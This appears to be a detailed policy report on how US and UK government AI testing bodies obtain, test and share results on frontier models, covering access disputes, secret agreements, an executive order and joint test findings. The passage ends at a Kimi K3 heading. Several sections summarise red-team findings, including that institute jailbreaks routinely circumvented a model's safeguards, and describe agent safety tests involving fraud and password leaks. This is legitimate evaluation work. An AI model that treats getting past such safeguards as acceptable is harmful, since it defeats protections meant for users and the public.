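The British institute is much larger than CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer reported that it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press later put the funding ratio at about eight to one. The two ratios differ largely because Transformer included half of a two-year, $10 million loan in CAISI's funding, for a total of about $15 million for the year, while the Associated Press counted only the annual $10 million. Mint reports that the British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. On 24 October 2026 the British government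 promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

This imbalance affects what each side could do with shared results. CAISI might lack the people to repeat a large British study, even with access to every file. UK AISI also seems to have more findings to share. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's output, because companies choose what to include, and the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments in June.

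Britain has the bigger testing team, but most of the models that it wants to test belong to American companies.

### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

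On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes the official as saying that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

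The best confirmation of Politico's account came from a British official who spoke to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. Nobody has established that the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, which came more than three weeks before Politico's story.

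The request doesn't appear to have breached the MoU. The summary gives neither institute a right to unreleased models, and the White House made the request to the companies, not to CAISI. The official's stated aim was to make US systems secure before partners saw the models. Testing in sequence could in principle help replication if the first team passed its protocol and results to the second, but the press accounts mention no plan to send American results to London.

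On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any general loss of access. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Politico's report had not mentioned Google. His speech therefore supports the Telegraph's account but does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing.

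Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction may have been longer or shorter.

In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited the arrangement to talks between ministers and technology executives, aided by a gathering that King Charles had hosted. Asked how long it would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December, UK AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It is unclear from the article whether the institute had access to the model before its release.

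## Agreements between AI developers and government testers

The 2024 memorandum between the two institutes is subordinate to any contract that either has signed with a developer, so those contracts determine what the other institute's team may see. The American contracts are unpublished, and most public knowledge of them comes from two NIST press releases and a few remarks by officials.

### The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

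CAISI announced its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding. The centre would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, and the two sides would research how to measure and reduce risks together.

Access after a model's release lets the centre check whether the product on sale behaves like the version it tested, and repeat a test that was rushed the first time. The announcement doesn't explain what makes a model "major" or who decides.

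It also says that CAISI planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". Such collaboration would be difficult if the British testers knew nothing of the American findings, so the memoranda or accompanying contracts presumably allowed some sharing. The two institutes' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, announced that November, supports this inference. But a list of suggested improvements can leave out the item-level results that a second team would need.

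### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements built on "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

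The sentence doesn't say which partnerships were renegotiated, but they were probably those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that these two companies renegotiated, and a spokesperson told Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that their partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead describes the renegotiated partnerships as earlier deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nobody has published the changes.

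| | August 2024 announcement | May 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Access | Before and after public release | Before and after public release |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards |
| Other testers | Feedback to companies in collaboration with UK AISI | Evaluators from across the US government may take part |
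| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Text of the agreements | Not attached | Not attached |

The 2026 announcement also describes CAISI's practice in general, so some of what looks new in the right-hand column may already have been true in 2024. "Frequently" implies that CAISI sometimes tests a model with its safeguards on, so a second team would have to know which version produced a given score.

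Evaluators from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. Another US agency could be a practical second team because it could work under the same agreement, with no new contract and no export problem. However, NIST doesn't say whether any agency has repeated another's test, and if two agencies relied on the same developer-supplied set-up, its faults would affect both their results. The announcement highlights cooperation among US agencies and mentions neither UK AISI nor any other foreign partner, though this doesn't prove that the new terms exclude allies.

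By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't list the evaluations or break them down by subject, so the total could include several tests of one model, or many tests unrelated to biology. It also doesn't say how many took place before release.

Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part. In June the New York Times reported, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, that Meta was the only major developer without an agreement and that the administration was pressing it to sign. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, but no signing has been announced.

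### The missing web page

The Commerce Department also briefly posted an announcement of the 2026 agreements on its own website. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the page showed an error message on 11 May and that the link later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

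The department deleted its press release, but this did not cancel the agreements, which it had never posted. In June Reuters still described the three companies as having agreed to give the government early access. The deletion of a single announcement made news, which mostly shows how little information outsiders have about the agreements.

### NIST's public contracts

NIST publishes some of its contracts with outside organisations. The closest in form to a testing agreement is a December 2023 template for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group that NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* dates to November 2023. This is not the agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other developer signed for model testing. A consortium contract has to suit many members, some of them competitors, while a testing agreement has two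 parties and covers an unreleased product. Organisations that join the successor consortium also sign a CRADA, but NIST offers that template only to "qualifying applicants".

Its sister centre for cybersecurity, the NCCoE, uses a similar type of contract. The NCCoE's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* covers proprietary information and publication in a single article, which makes sense because the parties must agree on what is secret before they can agree on who may publish. Proprietary information can include data created under the agreement as well as what a partner brings to it. Under the same definition, a testing contract could treat a model's answers to the government's questions as proprietary.

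The NCCoE contract also lists NIST's contractors in an appendix. Their staff may change during the project, and NIST must give members an updated list on request. NIST accepts no responsibility for what its contractors do. If a contractor were running a laboratory trial on a developer's unreleased model, the developer would probably want stronger protection, such as a promise of secrecy from the contractor itself.

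CRADA law largely lets the parties set their own procedures for reviewing publications and ending the agreement. The termination procedure matters for replication because, if a developer can withdraw and take its files, a team trying to repeat the tests six months later has nothing to compare its results with. A contract can prevent this by letting the laboratory keep its logs after the agreement ends, under the same duty of secrecy.

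NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* is a closer match in subject matter. It is a blank contract for a programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI. The provider agrees to send NIST software, access credentials and AI-generated data for research. The contract relies on NIST's general research powers, not on the statute for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), so NIST can receive access to a company's AI system without a CRADA. NIST called its 2024 agreements with developers memoranda, but it is unknown whether any of them is also legally a CRADA.

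### How US law protects a developer's secrets

The answer would affect which results the government may keep secret. The CRADA statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research, but not money for its partner. It has two rules on secrecy:

- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner under the agreement.
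- The laboratory may protect information that the joint research itself produces for up to five years, if that information would have counted as a trade secret or as confidential commercial information had it come from the partner. This protection can include an exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. A developer without a CRADA depends more on this exemption. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers therefore have good reason to get that assurance in writing.

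But an evaluation also produces information that the government did not obtain from anyone, because CAISI writes the questions, runs the test and calculates the score.

| Material | Without a CRADA | With a CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's notes on its safeguards | Fourth exemption | Statutory ban on disclosure |
| The model's answers to CAISI's questions | Arguable, since the company's model wrote them at CAISI's prompting | Protection for up to five years, if they are commercially sensitive |
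| CAISI's score | Fourth exemption doubtful, unless the score reveals something that the company supplied | Protection for up to five years, if it is commercially sensitive |
| CAISI's own questions | Other exemptions, or classification | Other exemptions, or classification |

Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. This discourages informal cooperation. Before sending a British colleague the logs from an unreleased model, a CAISI scientist would want to see a clause that permitted it, or the developer's written consent. The Act applies to American officials, so once UK AISI had the logs, the developer would depend on UK AISI's own promises and on British law.

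These laws restrict disclosure, but they don't give anyone a right to receive the information. A developer can waive most of its protection by consenting to disclosure, and a well-drafted agreement could include that consent from the start.

### Classified testing and the nuclear case

NIST says the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW makes the stronger claim that the models will be tested there. NIST's wording is consistent with testers doing most of the work on ordinary computers and moving only the most sensitive parts to a secure network.

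The best-known example of classified testing is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic says the NNSA began assessing Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024 and did some of the work in a top-secret environment. Anthropic's engineers without security clearances could not see the classified information needed to judge Claude's answers.

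The NNSA instead gave Anthropic something less sensitive, a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations, and tested it on invented conversations. In August 2025 the company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar.

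Anthropic succeeded in sharing a safeguard, but could not share the evaluation results behind it. A competitor could copy the classifier's design without learning what Claude had told the NNSA's experts or how they had marked its responses. Repeating the original evaluation would take another cleared team with access to the same model and the same classified answers. The 96% figure is also hard for outsiders to interpret, because invented conversations may be easier to sort than real ones.

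Most biological testing needs less secrecy than this, because studies of beginners can use a harmless organism and much of the relevant knowledge is already published.

### The British arrangements

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, but the British government has published more about its relations with them. It signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These are statements of intent with no legal force, and they cover public services, scientific research and investment as well as testing.

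Their commitments on evaluation are general. OpenAI agreed to share technical information with UK AISI to help the government understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. Google DeepMind said its research partnership with the institute includes access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, and will lead to joint reports. These commitments don't specify whether UK AISI may send CAISI a log file, or how long it must keep a finding confidential. The non-disclosure agreements and access terms that would cover these points are unpublished, as in the United States.

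Britain publishes the political agreement but withholds the working contract, while the United States has published neither for the five developers that CAISI has named. The British memoranda at least show what each government and company wanted the public to expect.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the US government began building a second route for testing, alongside CAISI's agreements. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Federal Register has published the full text.

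Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily submit an unfinished model to find out whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen their defences.

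The order's 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, which could be weeks before its public release. This is often misunderstood. For example, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the period as falling before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order's text.

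Even the full period would hardly be long enough for two laboratory trials with beginners, one after the other. A team can run question sets and many agent tasks in a month, however, and a second team might have time to repeat them if it started promptly.

The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens but was poor at cyberattacks would not be a covered frontier model under section 3. CAISI's agreements therefore remain the more important channel for biological tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work under the order, and they consult NIST, CAISI's parent, among others. CAISI still has some role in the resulting framework, according to CNA.

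The order calls for "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but doesn't define them. The word "use" implies limits on what officials may do with a model, as well as on whom they may tell about it. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives nobody an enforceable right to them. It doesn't mention repeating a test, and it states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of models.

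### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished but gave no details. The next day, the administration presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. On the day of the meeting, Forlini reported that it was unclear whether the text was final.

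People briefed on the meetings have described parts of the framework. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This definition may be wider than the order's, because "national-security risks" could include biology. However, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of hacking ability, as the order does.

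The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a separate press report of the exclusion, based on people familiar with the discussions. The exclusion is odd as a safety measure, since a developer can't recall an open model after release and testing it beforehand may be the last chance to act. It hinders replication less, since a second team can test the released model without anyone's permission.

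The administration decided not to publish the framework. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies outside the meeting had to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. Semafor had predicted this difficulty in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It also reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so its practical effect may be modest.

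The framework could still delay joint work with Britain. If it treats UK AISI as a trusted partner, the institute might have to wait up to 30 days while American agencies test a model. That would resemble the White House's request, reported in September, that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. But the list of trusted partners is unpublished, and none of the reports on that dispute establishes that the request came from the framework.

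The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and later reports do not mention its release. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs, CNA reported. The White House attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On 29 September six companies signed a second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that it is a one-page voluntary promise to set up internal controls and audits. In early December the signatories agreed to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord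 has added to the confusion because its deadlines are separate from the testing framework. They don't give CAISI or the NSA access to a model, and they don't show how the framework is working.

### Should the terms themselves be secret?

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that it makes developers more candid with government testers. Developers take part voluntarily and can share only the minimum. A company that expects competitors or the press to learn about a weak safeguard will tell testers less about it, and one that fears a leak may not supply a version of its model without safeguards. Secrecy about the tests also stops developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and it keeps hostile governments from learning what American agencies consider dangerous.

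NIST also says the 2026 agreements are flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. Officials can change a private agreement quickly, without public debate over each amendment.

Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether the terms are good. In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, complained more broadly to the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

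On 4 August, five Democratic senators put more specific questions to the administration, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, how the government would protect companies' confidential information, and how it would record the changes it asked developers to make, in keeping with freedom-of-information law. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

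The need for candour and security justifies withholding a model's weaknesses, the test questions and the threshold. It is a much weaker reason to hide the clauses on who may receive a result, what the recipient may do with it and how long the duty of secrecy lasts. A blank testing agreement need not reveal anything about a developer's model, just as NIST's blank ARIA contract reveals nothing about any provider's software.

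Publishing the actual agreements would be harder. One company may have won a concession that the others would then demand, and a clause that refers to a particular security measure could help an attacker. The government could remove such passages, or publish a standard form and note where an agreement departs from it. UK AISI could then tell in advance whether CAISI was free to send it a result, and a developer could see what its competitors had already accepted.

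## What joint tests by government institutes found and disclosed

The institutes' own test reports are the best public evidence of what their unpublished agreements allow in practice. CAISI and UK AISI published two long reports in late 2024, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the international network of institutes ran three exercises in which several governments worked on common tests. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a short assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The network's first exercise includes the clearest case of several teams running the same test, on school arithmetic, and finding out why their scores differed.

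### The two pre-deployment tests of 2024

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. CAISI, then called US AISI, and UK AISI tested both models before release and gave each company their initial findings. The institutes published their report on Sonnet on 19 November and their report on o1 on 18 December. They had access to each model for a "limited period" and did not specify the number of days.

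Both models are now outdated. Anthropic's later releases include Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by December 2026. Their scores are no guide to current risks, but the reports still show how the two institutes divided the work and what they were willing to publish.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" in biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with its June predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes its tests with the same phrase, but those tests left out safeguards and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. In the table below, the best comparison model's score is in brackets.

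| Domain | Institute and test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CAISI: five parts of LAB-Bench | Below experts on most parts | Below experts on most parts |
| Biology | UK AISI: test not described | Withheld | Withheld |
| Cyber | CAISI: Cybench, 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber | UK AISI: "apprentice" tasks from a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
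| Software and AI development | CAISI: MLAgentBench, a public set | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI: private software-engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI: private general-reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards | CAISI: public jailbreaks | Circumvented in most cases | Not tested |
| Safeguards | UK AISI: public and private jailbreaks | Routinely circumvented | Not tested |

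In the cyber rows, a model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. UK AISI's apprentice tasks require the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience. The MLAgentBench score is a model's average improvement to a machine-learning program, where 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved.

The institutes warned that the results don't indicate whether a model is safe to release, and that users with more time would probably find ways to get more out of it. They also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The version of o1 they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They rewrote prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but some faults remained. That version also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the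 public release, so a second team testing the public o1 a month later would have had a different model.

### American biology results and British silence

LAB-Bench is a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. CAISI used five of its eight categories, 1,166 questions in all, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. The full technical reports on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) show the accuracies in bar charts without exact figures, but they describe in the text how each model compared with the experts.

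| LAB-Bench category | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA: DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better, with tools | Weaker, but close with tools |
| CloningScenarios: multi-step cloning work | 33 | Significantly weaker | Weaker on single answers; equal by majority vote of 20 |
| ProtocolQA: laboratory procedures | 108 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
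| FigQA: figures in papers | 181 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA: tables in papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

CAISI gave the models a Python interpreter with biology software for the sequence and cloning questions, because the human experts had also used tools. Claude did significantly better on the sequence questions with these tools, but they had no clear effect on its cloning score. There were only 33 cloning questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the 600 sequence questions.

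CAISI also chose to adjust the human baseline, because the experts had been allowed to decline a question and CAISI's models had not. It gave each refusal the expected score of a random guess, so an expert who declined a question with four options received a quarter of a point.

For o1, CAISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 when the answer key had 379. Another team that accepted answers within one of the key would have reported noticeably higher scores from the same answers.

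All these questions concern ordinary research. CAISI said it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons, and that laboratory studies with human participants would give a better idea of real-world effects. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the o1 biology tests.

Both reports contain the same single sentence about the British biology results, "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." The institute therefore had findings, but it gave no reason for withholding them, and neither report describes its test. It may have tested something closer to weapons than LAB-Bench, which would explain the decision not to publish, but that is a guess. The reports don't disclose whether CAISI saw the British findings. The institutes say only that they worked together on methods and interpretation.

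### Did either institute repeat the other's test?

The US and UK institutes apparently did not run the same tests. They used different tasks for cyber and software development, and different sets of harmful requests for safeguards. Outsiders cannot compare the biology tests, but "separate but complementary" and "each ran independent tests" both describe a division of work. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reasonably put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel.

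The safeguards tests came closest to checking a result by a second method. Both teams got around Claude's safeguards using partly different attacks, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's techniques. But each institute refers separately to the version of the safeguards it tested, so they may not have tested the same version.

CAISI repeated the evaluation in the LAB-Bench paper, but none of UK AISI's work. As in the paper, it ran the benchmark without tools and let models decline to answer, and it labelled the charts "Paper Replication". CAISI needed no agreement to do this because the benchmark's creators had published their questions and method.

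The December report also provides an accidental check on the November one, because it includes the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model. In CAISI's tests, its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, or one more challenge out of 40. Its score on UK AISI's apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%, but the number of tasks fell from 14 to 13. Five successes in November and six in December would match those percentages.

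The MLAgentBench results are harder to explain. Sonnet scored 57% in November, but the best comparison model in December scored only 49%. If CAISI included Sonnet in that comparison, Sonnet's score had fallen by at least 8 points within a month. By then the institutes were accessing the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, and CAISI may also have changed its agent or tasks. Neither institute mentions the drop in its web summary. If one institute's score can change this much between two reports, a gap of the same size between two institutes would be hard to interpret without the logs.

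The o1 report also gives inconsistent scores for the model on the apprentice tasks, with 46% in the summary of cyber findings and 36% in the detailed results. The 36% figure is probably right because the web summary also gives it, but readers can't check by counting successes because UK AISI did not publish results for each task.

CAISI's o1 report gives item-level results for Cybench, listing how often each model solved each of the 40 challenges in ten attempts. o1 solved everything the other models solved plus three cryptography challenges, one of them on every attempt and another only once. CAISI could therefore publish item-level results on an unreleased model from a private company, at least for a public test, but for biology it published totals. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the transcripts and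 gave their opinions on the models' strengths, which is a form of re-analysis by other agencies of the same government.

### The network's first exercise: three teams, one arithmetic test

In October and November 2024, CAISI, UK AISI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this a proof of concept. The members knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but this mattered little because they wanted to learn how to test together.

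All three teams ran GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning, but the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British one and 96.4% in the American one. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much they let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

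This is the best example of replication in the public record of joint government testing. Singapore revised its score after seeing the others, but the teams had found specific faults in the logs, which is a much better reason to revise a score than a gap alone. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, and their final scores differed by 0.2 points. The British score was 1.4 points below Singapore's and 1.6 below the American one, perhaps because the British team used different examples, but the institutes don't explain the remaining gap.

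The teams deliberately varied the prompts on the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension. It includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something. The benchmark uses F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

| Team | Prompting | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No examples, written-out reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |
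| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |

The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points on the same model and test. Since the American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the scores don't show which change helped more. Only the American team ran the third benchmark, a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

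The teams did not need a confidentiality agreement with the developer for any of this. The model and the tests were public and the answers were harmless, so the teams could send each other everything. None of those conditions would have held for a biology test of an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

### The exercises of 2025

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold up in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the work and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Members translated 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking into the other nine languages, or checked the translations. Another model marked the answers, and people in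 each participating institute checked the marks in their own languages.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with differences generally within 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking produced the worst results. Vij and colleagues name the two models but report their scores under the labels A and B, so an outsider who reruns the prompts can't tell which published scores to compare the results with.

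Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, its own open-source software (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), and the other participants did the translation and marking. However, Australia and Japan ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves, using the same settings, to see whether slightly different hosting changed the results. Singapore also reran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough to rely on a single run.

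*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the arrangement from Kenya's side. Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, and no record shows that it had a right to. The paper calls this "extractive collaboration". The term is harsh, given that the harm categories were open to discussion, but the point about independence is sound, because a participant that only marks answers can find marking errors but not faults in how the test was run.

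In its third exercise, published in July 2025, the network turned to testing agents and split the work into two strands. Singapore led the first, in which two models used simulated tools on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. One task was to post some messages from a file, and one of the messages contained a password. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 underlying tasks, ten of them from Kenya. Translation into eight more languages brought the total to roughly 1,500.

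UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, and that in their best languages one model reached about 57% and the other about 35%. Two further models marked the results and disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, mostly by being too lenient. A second team that saved money by using only a model as marker could therefore rate the agents considerably safer than human markers would. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marks on the English tasks, but this did not test the runs themselves.

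UK AISI led the second strand, on cyberattacks. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. To make sure their three set-ups were consistent, the teams began with a shared baseline: a randomness setting of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Each team then varied something different.

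- More randomness lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's.
- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.
- Faults in the virtual machines turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed.

The last result is the most useful to anyone repeating the tests, because only the transcript shows whether a model failed for lack of skill or because a machine was broken. Institutes from Australia, Canada, Kenya, Korea and the EU, including three that had not run the tests, read the transcripts. The network warned that it had tried few variations on only two models, so the effects might not carry over to stronger ones.

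The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, so after the pilot, the network's joint tests did not show whether CAISI and UK AISI would get the same score. None of the three exercises tested biological capabilities.

### A year of guidance

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network took its present name in December 2025 and that Britain became its coordinator. Since then the network has focused on written guidance. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the members had agreed on principles for reproducibility and transparency. They were still discussing what information evaluators should share, which is the harder question for confidentiality agreements.

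The institutes met in Seoul in July, when the network completed its first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting but mentions no new joint test, and there doesn't appear to have been a fourth exercise in 2026. To coincide with the meeting, Canada's institute published a partial answer to the question from February. It argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but for withholding chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear datasets, both to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of training data. A second team could then learn how the first one worked, but would need a confidential channel to get the questions.

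### Kimi K3

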